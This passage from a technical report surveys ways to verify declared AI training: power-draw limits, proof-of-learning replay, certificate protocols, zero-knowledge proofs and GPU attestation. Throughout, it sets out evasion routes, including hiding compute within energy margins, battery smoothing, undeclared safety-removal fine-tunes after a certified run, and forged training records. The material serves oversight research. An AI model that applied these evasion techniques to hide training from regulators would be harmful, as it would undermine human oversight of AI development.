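A verifier could also use the total energy to set an upper limit on how much undeclared work a machine has done. In their companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator really ran the work it declared and that the meter is accurate. The verifier still does not know how much energy each operation used, so an operator can run the declared work with less energy, use the savings for hidden work, and keep the total within the range for an honest run.

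Let h be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. The largest amount of hidden work, β, as a share of the same capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

- Energy: (h × (r_high − r_low) + o) ÷ r_hidden
- Time: (1 − h) × γ

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term o is the uncertainty in overhead power, such as idle draw, expressed as energy per operation at full speed, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work's format.

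On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each declared 16-bit operation and at least 0.51 for each hidden 8-bit operation. The overhead uncertainty was 41 watts, or 0.132 picojoules per operation. The A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so γ is 2. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

- Energy: (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16
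- Time: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 116% of the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. This is an upper limit, because an operator may not be able to reach all the favourable extremes at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, which they consider highly likely for frontier training, the upper limit falls to 66%.

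Even 66% of a data centre's computation could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In 90 days, 10,000 A100s could perform up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations. If the single-GPU result applied to all of them, the operator could hide up to 1.6 × 10²⁵. This is only a rough estimate, because Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out a limit for a whole facility.

The verifier can tighten the limit by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. If the result is within 0.05 picojoules per operation of the figure for the operator's machine, the limit falls from 116% to 34%. Kimpson and colleagues assumed the 0.05-picojoule margin after comparing A100s of the same type, which differed by 2–3%.

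But the energy per operation also depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed. Unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100%. Nobody yet has a deployable way to check the clock speed without trusting the operator. The paper's lowest limit, 5.9%, also holds only if the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

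### Other loads with a similar rhythm

An alarm from the tracker means that something behind the meter is drawing power in a steady rhythm, but it need not be training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with similar cycles, including a program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched back and forth, and a chatbot service whose requests arrived in regular waves. They tested three classifiers that used several features of the power trace, and each labelled at least 97% of the traces as training.

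Real inference can also be more regular than the random fluctuations in their model. Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests running at once, all with answers of the same length. The requests finished and restarted together, so power rose and fell every 2.5 to 26.4 seconds, depending on the model and the GPUs. The fastest cycle, at 0.4 cycles per second, is within the tracker's range. Ordinary users ask for answers of different lengths, which would blur the pattern, and the power swings of unsynchronized servers would partly cancel out. A company processing a large batch of similar documents might still trigger an alarm.

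Hardware can also produce a rhythm in the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power management of a single A100 produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. They suggest that a verifier keep a list of such frequencies for each site and discount them. But an operator who knew the list could move its training rhythm to one of them.

### Power-smoothing equipment

Data-centre owners have good reasons to remove the power swings that the detector needs, so a verifier could not treat smoothing equipment as evidence of cheating. Fast swings can damage generators and transformers, and Jensen and colleagues report that authorities have refused some new data centres because of these swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-reliability guidance that recommends smoothing GPU power and storing energy in racks, and that points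 towards limits on oscillating demand.

Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider system places a battery and an electrical filter between a rack and the rest of the building. In tests on a 10-kilowatt prototype, it turned a sudden 80% drop in power into a gradual change lasting 30 seconds or more. With this smoothing, a site meter would record little of a power swing that repeats every second. The operator would not have to change its software or slow its chips, so this would probably be a much cheaper way to disguise a workload than using 93% more compute.

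Other smoothing methods would hide less from the verifier. The capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks absorb only power changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds, too short to hide a one-second cycle. Some operators could fill the dips by giving the GPUs extra calculations, but when Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar technique, the tracker still detected every run. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes starting jobs a few seconds apart so that their peaks and dips partly cancel, but this would do little to hide one run that takes up most of a site.

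If the battery serves the whole site, the verifier can put its meter between the battery and the computers. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the battery itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier would need a meter in every rack. That would sacrifice some of the privacy of a site meter, which shows when a lab starts, pauses or ends a large run but very little about the model.

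### Asynchronous training and several sites

The tracker depends on all the chips taking each step together. Kimpson and colleagues did not test fully asynchronous training, which has no common step and might produce no rhythm. The closest case they tested was training whose steps drifted and slipped out of time. The three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of those traces.

Reinforcement learning could be hard to identify even when the chips work together. In the CantoneseLLM run described earlier, the model spent about six minutes of a typical step generating text. Many five-minute windows would therefore contain only inference.

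A developer can also spread a run over several sites that exchange updates only occasionally. The chips within each site would normally still take their steps together, so a local meter could detect the run if it used enough of the site's power. In the simulations, the classifiers always detected training that shared the load equally with unrelated work. Detection still worked when Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run to 20% of the load, but they gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. It is therefore unclear whether the tracker would find a run that used a fifth of a site's power while the rest went to inference.

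Even if the verifier found training at every site, the power readings would not show whether the sites were working on the same model. The sites' power rhythms need not match, because each site takes its steps independently between exchanges. The verifier would need network records or the operator's own training records to find out.

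## Proof-of-learning and the training certificates that followed

Power meter readings can show that a workload is probably training, but not which model the developer is training, on what data or from what starting point. To establish those details, a verifier needs the developer's records and some way to check them. The most direct check is to repeat part of the training and see whether it gives the same result.

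In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this idea. They wanted to help an owner prove that it had trained a model someone else had copied, and to help a customer check that rented machines had done the training it paid for. AI governance researchers later adapted the protocol for oversight.

### Replaying a training run

The protocol uses hashes as short fingerprints of files, because a file's hash changes completely if anyone alters the file.

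1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which training examples it used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a date. It cannot change the record afterwards without the verifier noticing.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
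4. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first one, and repeats the k steps with the recorded examples and settings.
5. The verifier measures the distance between the weights it obtained, W′, and the weights the trainer saved, W. It accepts the segment if distance(W′, W) ≤ δ.

The check on the starting weights can separate pretraining from fine-tuning, which power and telemetry readings could not do reliably. Pretraining starts from random numbers that follow a known distribution, so the verifier can test whether the weights in each layer fit that distribution. In the experiments, a small image-recognition network called ResNet-20 failed this test after an average of seven training steps, and the larger ResNet-50 failed it after one. Both networks were still barely better than guessing when they failed.

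If the starting weights are not random, the trainer also has to supply a proof for the earlier model, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model could not provide one, because they don't have the original developer's checkpoints. A verifier checking only the fine-tuning could accept the published weights as a known starting point.

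### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

Two honest training runs with the same data, settings and starting weights do not end with identical weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. GPUs split sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can change from one run to the next or between GPU models. Each training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences accumulate.

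Jia and colleagues measured the error between a replayed model and the original as a percentage of the distance between two networks trained independently from different starting points. For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.1% when they replayed one step at a time, but about 96% when they replayed the whole run of 200 passes through the data, so the replayed model was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated one. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations reduced the error to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50.

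The verifier therefore has to replay short segments and set δ above the largest honest error but well below the distance between unrelated models. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the training data, every 390 steps, was frequent enough in these experiments. Many developers do that anyway in case a run crashes.

For a large language model, the checkpoints take up much more space. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier on 15 trillion tokens, with four million tokens per step, takes 3.75 million steps, so a checkpoint every 1,000 steps gives 3,750 segments. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimiser's data, which brings each checkpoint to roughly 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes. The full record would take up about 3.2 petabytes. A company that can afford 4.4 million H100-hours of training can also afford this much storage.

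### What the 2022 security analysis concluded

Jia and colleagues had no formal proof that their protocol was secure, but argued from experiments that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) overturned that argument. Most of the protocol's inventors co-wrote the paper, which presented false records that passed verification under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed.

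With an ideal tolerance δ, a verifier would accept every honest segment and reject every false one, but nobody has a precise enough model of how rounding noise affects training to calculate that value. Any δ large enough for honest trainers also leaves some room for dishonest ones. The choice of segments was also a problem. To save work, the 2021 verifier replayed only the largest weight changes in each pass, on the theory that a fake would contain unusually large jumps. Fang and colleagues found that a trainer who knows this rule can influence which segments the verifier checks.

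A formal guarantee would also require a proof that someone who already has the finished weights cannot construct a plausible training history with less computation than training takes. Many different sequences of weights can lead to a good model, and mathematicians do not know whether the final weights determine the sequence that produced them. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure protocol would require a better theory of deep learning. They had not developed a practical attack that exploits this gap, and they thought that making trainers commit to their data in advance was a promising defence.

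Jia and colleagues designed the protocol to stop someone from claiming a model without doing the computation to train it. An overseer faces a harder problem, because a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to do all of that computation and more. A rule that makes lying require a lot of computation would not necessarily stop that developer.

### How many segments to replay

The trainer cannot influence which segments are checked if the verifier chooses them at random, and only after the trainer has committed to the whole record. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays n of them, the chance that it misses every false segment is about (1 − s)ⁿ. With 5% false segments and 60 replays, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

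| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 replays miss them all | Replays needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a very long run in which replaying a false segment always exposes it. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 60 replays would repeat 1.6% of the training. That is about 70,000 H100-hours, or $140,000 at two dollars an hour. This would be a reasonable price for checking that a developer trained most of a model as described.

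The same audit would almost certainly miss a short safety-removal stage. This report's example, a fine-tune on ten million tokens, would take fewer than three steps at this batch size, or a few hundred at the smaller batch sizes common in fine-tuning. Either way, it fits inside one segment of 1,000 steps. Replaying 60 of the 3,750 segments at random would include that one 1.6% of the time.

A verifier can improve on this by sampling each training stage separately instead of sampling stages in proportion to their length. The stages after pretraining are usually much smaller, and repeating the whole ten-million-token fine-tune would take only three GPU-hours. So if a developer declares a short fine-tune and hands over its data, a verifier can replay the entire run and read the data the model learned from.

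However, a dishonest developer might not declare that stage. It could finish a certified run, copy the final weights and fine-tune the copy for eleven minutes. Every segment of the certified record would still be true, so even a complete replay would find nothing wrong. The certificate applies only to the weights at the end of the record, so a verifier has to compare them with the weights the developer releases. It can do this by comparing hashes if the model is downloadable. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the verifier would also need evidence of which weights those servers loaded, from trusted hardware or from checks on the model's outputs. A different hash would not prove misconduct, since developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes the hash.

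### Early plans for oversight

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) tried to extend proof-of-learning to training runs that a developer does not declare. He proposed that the chips themselves keep evidence of training. At random times, a chip's built-in software would pause the work, save a copy of the model weights in its memory and record a hash of them. Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce, for each hash, a record of the training that produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

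The same sampling arithmetic gives the number of inspections needed. Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s uses twice that much in a training run, and each chip saves its weights about once every ten days. If the part of the run beyond the limit takes a month, it occupies at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the company's total, and 95% of those will have saved at least one copy. Inspectors would need to examine about 63 random chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one of those copies. For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which would require about 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

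Shavit excluded small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing large models from the plan because it would be unlikely to catch them. For example, a safety-removal run that takes sixteen chips eleven minutes uses about 0.12 chip-days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them would save one during the run, and an inspector would then still have to pick that chip.

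The plan was also incomplete. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The plan still needed a method of checking the owner's training records that would work against a determined government.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied how to check a developer's training records in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They found that language models briefly memorise text they have just trained on. To measure this, a verifier can subtract the model's error on a passage the developer claims to have used from its average error on text it never trained on. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then fade. The jump is missing or too small if the developer made up the checkpoints or left much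 of the declared data out of training.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to one billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data in each segment took about 1.3% as much computation as the training. To stop developers from choosing a convenient starting point or data order, their method generates both from a hash of the entire dataset, so changing one character of the data would reorder all of it.

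The memorisation test can reveal missing data but not extra data, because the verifier can only test passages it knows about. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for a safety-removal run. Choi and colleagues could detect extra data by replaying the segment that contained it, even when they had added only 5% computer code to ordinary web text, but they expected to miss modest additions to a small number of segments. Memorisation also seemed weaker towards the end of training. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

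### Making cheating unprofitable

Fang and colleagues had shown how hard it would be to rule out every false record, so some researchers tried to make false records unprofitable instead. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for blockchains, on which strangers pay each other for computing. The protocol assigns the random seeds for training, which removes most of the need for a tolerance, and a verifier repeats randomly chosen stages. Trainers who skip work lose money if the verifier catches them, and they are more likely to be caught the more they skip.

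For a run with E passes through the data, the compute needed for verification, as a share of training compute, scales as (log E)/E. If the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as its reward, the share falls to order 1/E. For 100 passes, ignoring constant factors, these shares are about 5% and 1%. A pretraining run that uses most of its data only once would have to count shorter stages instead of passes.

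*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same economic reasoning to companies that hire a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training rules. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and posts a hash of those states on a blockchain. The system waits until the hash is posted before randomly choosing intervals for a committee to replay.

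The committee compares gradients instead of weights. Su and colleagues argue that turning a gradient into a weight change can shrink the traces of tampering, and that a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. They replayed honest training on ten types of GPU to learn how much the gradients normally differ, then set limits across the range of differences, from the smallest to the largest. In the main tests, at most 0.43% of honest steps exceeded these limits. When they reused the limits with other settings and datasets, the highest rate was 1.1%.

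The gradient test detected every kind of tampering tried on the intervals that the committee opened. With 2,000 steps between saved states, all the targeted manipulations of a language model succeeded under a weight-distance test like the one from 2021, and none succeeded under the gradient test. A standard benchmark could not replace replay. In one experiment, manipulated training changed the model's answers in all ten chosen cases but changed its overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

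The overhead figures come from fine-tuning 24.9 million parameters of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, over a projected one million steps. With a committee of five and 5% of the intervals open to audit, the system needed 14.3% more computation than training without verification. The provider had to store about 46 gibibytes of saved states, compared with 91 tebibytes if it had saved every step.

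At that setting, there are 500 intervals and the committee opens 25, so it has a 5% chance of opening any particular one. The penalty is supposed to make up for the low odds. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 is enough for a job of this size, but the deposit has to grow with what the provider gains by cheating. By their formula, if tampering with one interval were worth $1 million, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. No realistic deposit would deter a government that wants a secret military model.

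The protocol protects customers from a dishonest provider, so it also checks the wrong party for a cloud company worried about misuse by dishonest customers. If a customer's published task were to remove a model's safety training, a valid certificate would confirm that the provider had done it properly. The operator would learn the run's purpose by reading the published data, which requires no replay.

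### Cheaper records and more frequent checks

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier could avoid most of the replay by checking statistics from the run. The trainer reports measures such as the size and spread of the gradients at every step. The verifier trains its own reference model to learn what statistics from an honest run look like, then flags runs that differ. It also replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

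Nearly all the detection came from the replays. When a trainer skipped part of the run and filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, none of the three statistical detectors did much better than chance. Replay caught every run in which half the training was missing and almost every run in which 30% was missing. When 10% was missing, 31% to 47% of false runs passed; the sampling formula had predicted about 35%.

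One of these false runs passed because the tolerance was loose. The segment chosen for replay was partly genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65 that the verifier had set from its own noisy replays. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate that if a trainer tampered with only one segment, ten replays would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of finding that segment.

The experiments used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. The replays themselves took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The most practical contribution may be a way to reduce storage. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of its checkpoints, keeps those the verifier chooses for replay and deletes the rest, which cut the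 storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the trainer learns the choices during training, it knows when the verifier has made its last one and can cheat after that without being caught. The guarantee requires the choices to stay secret until the end of the run, so the trainer would have to keep all its checkpoints until then.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step instead of saving occasional checkpoints. At each update, the software projects the weights onto a fixed set of random directions, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes the result. It also hashes the training data and the optimiser's state. Each signed entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the trainer cannot remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. During training, the software replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random.

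They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two H100s, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. In the earlier example of a $43 million rental, 19% more time would cost about $8 million. The overhead could be higher or lower on thousands of chips, where training involves far more communication and the software would have to coordinate many more copies of the record.

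Replaying single steps at a fixed rate is better for catching short false stages than replaying a fixed number of long segments. If a false stage lasts 300 steps and the software replays each step with a 1% probability, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however long the rest of the run is. This method would still easily miss a handful of false steps, but a fine-tune that removes a model's safety training usually takes more than that.

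The fingerprints can also reveal some training done after the certified run, if the verifier can obtain the model. Liu and Sharma tried to change the outputs of a finished 100-million-parameter model while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check detected every altered model they reported. They did not test a modified model that only its developer could see.

The low overhead depends on trusting software on the trainer's machine. The program that signs the record is scrambled to make it hard to alter or copy, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot defeat it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, their first application, but it is much riskier for a treaty, because a state would control the machine and could spend months taking the program apart. Liu and Sharma also describe a stronger version that relies on cryptographic proofs, but their speed measurements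 come from the version with scrambled software.

### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, and a verifier can check it without seeing the private inputs. For training, those inputs would be the data and the weights. The verifier would not have to trust the trainer's hardware or replay any steps. A proof that covered every step would also avoid the gaps left by checking only a sample of steps.

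Producing a zero-knowledge proof of training requires a great deal of extra computation from the trainer. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first such proof for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with ten million parameters. If proving time scaled linearly with parameter count, each update of a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost two hours to prove, and all 3.75 million updates would take one machine about 800 years. Many machines could share the work, but the total computing cost would still be prohibitive.

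Proving fine-tuning with LoRA is much closer to practical. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds on average at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. If each step covers one text of that length, a run on ten million tokens needs about 4,900 steps, and the proofs would take about 23 hours at rank 8 or 42 hours at rank 16. A laptop can check the proof of a step in about eight milliseconds and the final proof for the run in about 0.18 seconds.

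*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training without proving the individual steps. It requires a proof of only one forward pass, so the computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of the run. It handled models about a hundred times larger than the largest handled by any earlier system in its comparison. However, because the proof leaves out the individual updates, it cannot show what each stage of training did, which limits its use to a verifier trying to identify the kind of training.

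*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reported that the resources needed to generate proofs were still the main obstacle in November 2026. Its measurements showed no single bottleneck that better hardware could remove, and the proving machines ran out of memory before data transfer speed became the limit.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a verifier must know the training procedure to check a zero-knowledge proof of training, and that companies often treat this procedure as a trade secret. An overseer could therefore learn whether a declared run used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The data stays hidden, however, so a proof of correct fine-tuning would look equally valid for customer-service transcripts and for examples chosen to remove a model's refusals. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* addresses this by linking the proof to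 a fixed dataset and a stated data policy, but someone still has to inspect the dataset or write a policy precise enough for a computer to check.

### Who has to cooperate

All these methods need the trainer's help. A cloud company that rents out bare machines has no checkpoints or data order to replay, so it would have to make record-keeping a condition of the rental. A government could impose the same requirement on a lab with its own data centre.

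| Method | Largest test | Reported cost | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Image-recognition networks | Checkpoint storage and selected replays | Checkpoints, settings and the data for replayed steps |
| Choi and colleagues | Language models with up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replays | Data, weights and code |
| Su and colleagues | Cost measured for 24.9 million trained parameters | 14.3% more computation at a 5% audit | The task, its data and the audited states |
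| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | Training plan, data, statistics and sampled checkpoints |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Starting state, signed record and, for some checks, final weights |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step | The proof and the training procedure |

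The methods that reveal the most about the kind of training also reveal the most about the company. With the full training record, a verifier can see whether the starting weights were random, count the steps, and read the examples. A safety-removal run would be obvious if the record included one. But a frontier developer would be handing over its most valuable secrets, and the verifier would need similar hardware to replay the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the verification on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only the result leaves the cluster.

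Under Jia and colleagues' scheme, a trainer can keep its dataset private until the verifier asks for particular examples. This protects less of the data the more passes the trainer makes over it. If the verifier replays 5% of the steps and the trainer used each example once, the verifier sees about 5% of the data. If the trainer made 200 passes in a different order each time, the verifier would see almost all of it.

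Training Witnesses reveals less to the verifier, who can check whether the trainer used a particular text and could therefore look for a known collection of harmful examples without reading the rest of the data. But the fingerprints match only exact passages, so the verifier would not find a new collection or a reworded version of an old one.

In reinforcement learning, a verifier could treat the model's generated answers as data and replay the weight updates, but that would not show that the model produced those answers or that the scoring program gave them the recorded scores. The verifier would have to check both separately.

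An operator could also compare certificates with its account records to look for undeclared training. If a tenant's certificates covered only half of the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated for the 90-day rental, the operator would have good reason to ask about the rest. But an error of five percentage points in the assumed utilisation changes that estimate by 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the operator could detect an undeclared frontier run this way but not a short fine-tune.

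## Hardware attestation of a training job

A verifier has to repeat some of the training to check a proof-of-learning record, but attestation lets it rely on the hardware that did the work. An attestation is a statement about which software a machine has loaded, signed with a key that the hardware protects. If that software is a training program that reviewers have read, the signature can also cover the program's record of what it trained.

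Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cloud companies rent these out as confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on physical servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has, and detects attempts to alter the contents.

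### From start-up to signature

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, beginning with code fixed in the chip. The hardware stores these hashes, which engineers call measurements. For a confidential virtual machine, the processor also measures the software that the machine starts with.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
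3. The hardware combines the challenge with the measurements and signs the result with a private key that the operator cannot read.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the maker has not revoked the key and that the report contains the right challenge. It then compares the measurements with known values for software it accepts.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of signing on Intel processors. The processor first issues a report that only that processor can authenticate. A separate protected program then checks the report and converts it into a signed "quote" that outsiders can verify.

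### What current chips attest

Intel says a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own, so a verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's part. Each GPU has an identifying key fused into the chip and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and then checks its attestation.

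NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier receives. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU, most of which record whether a certificate, signature or reference file passed a check. Others give the GPU's model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging were enabled. No entry identifies the program, the AI model or the data.

The CPU's quote also covers the software the virtual machine started with, but this is not enough to determine what kind of training took place. Suppose a tenant starts a machine containing Linux, NVIDIA's driver and PyTorch, a common library for training and running neural networks. The tenant could use it to pretrain a model, fine-tune it, remove its refusals or serve it to customers. The start-up measurements would be the same in each case, because the tenant loads the script and data afterwards.

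Software inside the virtual machine can close this gap by adding a value to the quote before the hardware signs it. The hardware does not check whether the value is true. The signature shows only which software supplied the value, so the verifier has to know that the software records its work correctly.

The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. NVIDIA designs the GPU and its firmware, certifies the GPU's keys, produces the reference values for each driver and firmware version, and distributes those values through its own online service. Most of the GPU's confidential-computing software was still closed to outside inspection when *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined its security. A cloud company may find this acceptable, but a government checking treaty compliance might not want to depend so heavily on one foreign company.

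An operator also cannot assume that a tenant has attested just because a GPU is working in confidential mode. The driver accepts no work until something marks the GPU as ready. Attestation software normally does this, but a user can also do it manually, according to NVIDIA's August release notes (2025). So the operator has to ask for the signed evidence and check it.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found confidential H100s in production only at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. For Azure, the draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) defines a common format for reporting the combined attestation results from a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs.

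Scale is a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed each confidential virtual machine to use either one GPU or all eight Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) in a server, but the links between the eight GPUs were unencrypted. It did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which large clusters use to move data directly between GPUs in different servers. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt the links between GPUs in a server. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still described current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training.

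### A signed fine-tuning run

Attestation is more practical for a small job, such as the earlier LoRA fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens. Eight H100s would finish it in about 15 minutes, and the model's 140 gigabytes of weights fit in their combined 640 gigabytes of memory.

Suppose reviewers have read a fine-tuning program, built it from its source code and published its measurement. The tenant starts it in a confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs. The program hashes the base model, each training example as it reads it, and the finished model. It also counts the tokens. It records these results with the verifier's challenge and the GPUs' attestation results, and includes a hash of the record in the CPU's quote. The verifier receives the record and the quote.

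| Evidence in the record and quote | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the program | Compare it with the version the reviewers read |
| Hash of the base model | Compare it with a published model |
| Hash of the dataset | Check any dataset that the tenant later hands over |
| Method: LoRA, rank 16 | Rule out full fine-tuning in this job |
| Token count: 10 million | Estimate the compute: 4 × 70 billion × 10 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
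| Hash of the finished model | Compare it with the weights that the tenant releases |

If everything matches, the verifier can conclude that the reviewed program used LoRA to fine-tune a known model on ten million tokens and produced these weights. A reviewed pretraining program could provide similar evidence by generating random starting weights and recording the seed.

As with a zero-knowledge proof, the dataset's contents remain unknown, so the job could still be a safety-removal run. The hash does prevent the tenant from later showing an inspector a harmless dataset and claiming it was the one used. An overseer could also allow training only on datasets it had already reviewed, but then even a tiny correction to a dataset would require another approval.

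The verifier also depends on how well the program was reviewed. If the program can load extra code from a settings file without recording it, a tenant could change the training without changing the measurement. The base model's hash is useful only if the verifier recognises it. If the tenant starts from a private model, an earlier run may already have removed its safety training.

The record covers only one job. The tenant could copy the finished model and fine-tune it again elsewhere, as with a replayed training certificate. The signature also doesn't show what other work ran on the same machines. Eight GPUs provide 192 GPU-hours a day, and this job accounts for about two of them.

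Chantasantitam and colleagues have built a system much like this example. Their prototype runs on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100s. Their design covers pretraining, fine-tuning, quantisation (compressing a model's weights), evaluation and chat sessions. A developer can prove facts about these operations without showing the verifier its models or datasets.

Large datasets often stay on disk outside the protected memory, where the operator could alter them after the program has hashed them, and training programs usually read them in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each example when the program uses it, and combine the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. Common operations took less than 11% longer with this system than in a confidential machine without these records.

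A formal verification tool also confirmed that a dishonest developer could not forge the evidence, assuming that the CPU and GPU hardware works as its makers describe. The analysis excludes physical attacks and leaves leaks through timing and similar signals to other defences.

Fully fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 840 gigabytes for the weights and optimiser data alone, so it would not fit on eight H100s. The tenant would need at least two servers, each with its own attestation, and proof that they exchanged data only with each other. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build models, leaves attestation across several training machines to future work.

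### Signed claims about a model's history

An organisation could also use signed records to decide which models to admit to its own systems. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint for this, called a promotion gate. The gate would check the claims that accompany a model, dataset or software package, then allow the item, block it or quarantine it for a person to review.

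They define six kinds of training claim:

- the identity and version of the data, and how the developer sampled it
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment
- a hashed summary of settings such as the optimiser, learning rate and batch size
- a hashed description of the type of chip and its software
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and outputs

Six release claims cover the model's identity, its file format, any code inside it, security scans, evaluation results and the permissions it needs to run. Together, the data, code and settings would usually show whether a developer had pretrained or fine-tuned a model. Since the settings appear only as a hash, the verifier would have to ask the developer for the settings themselves.

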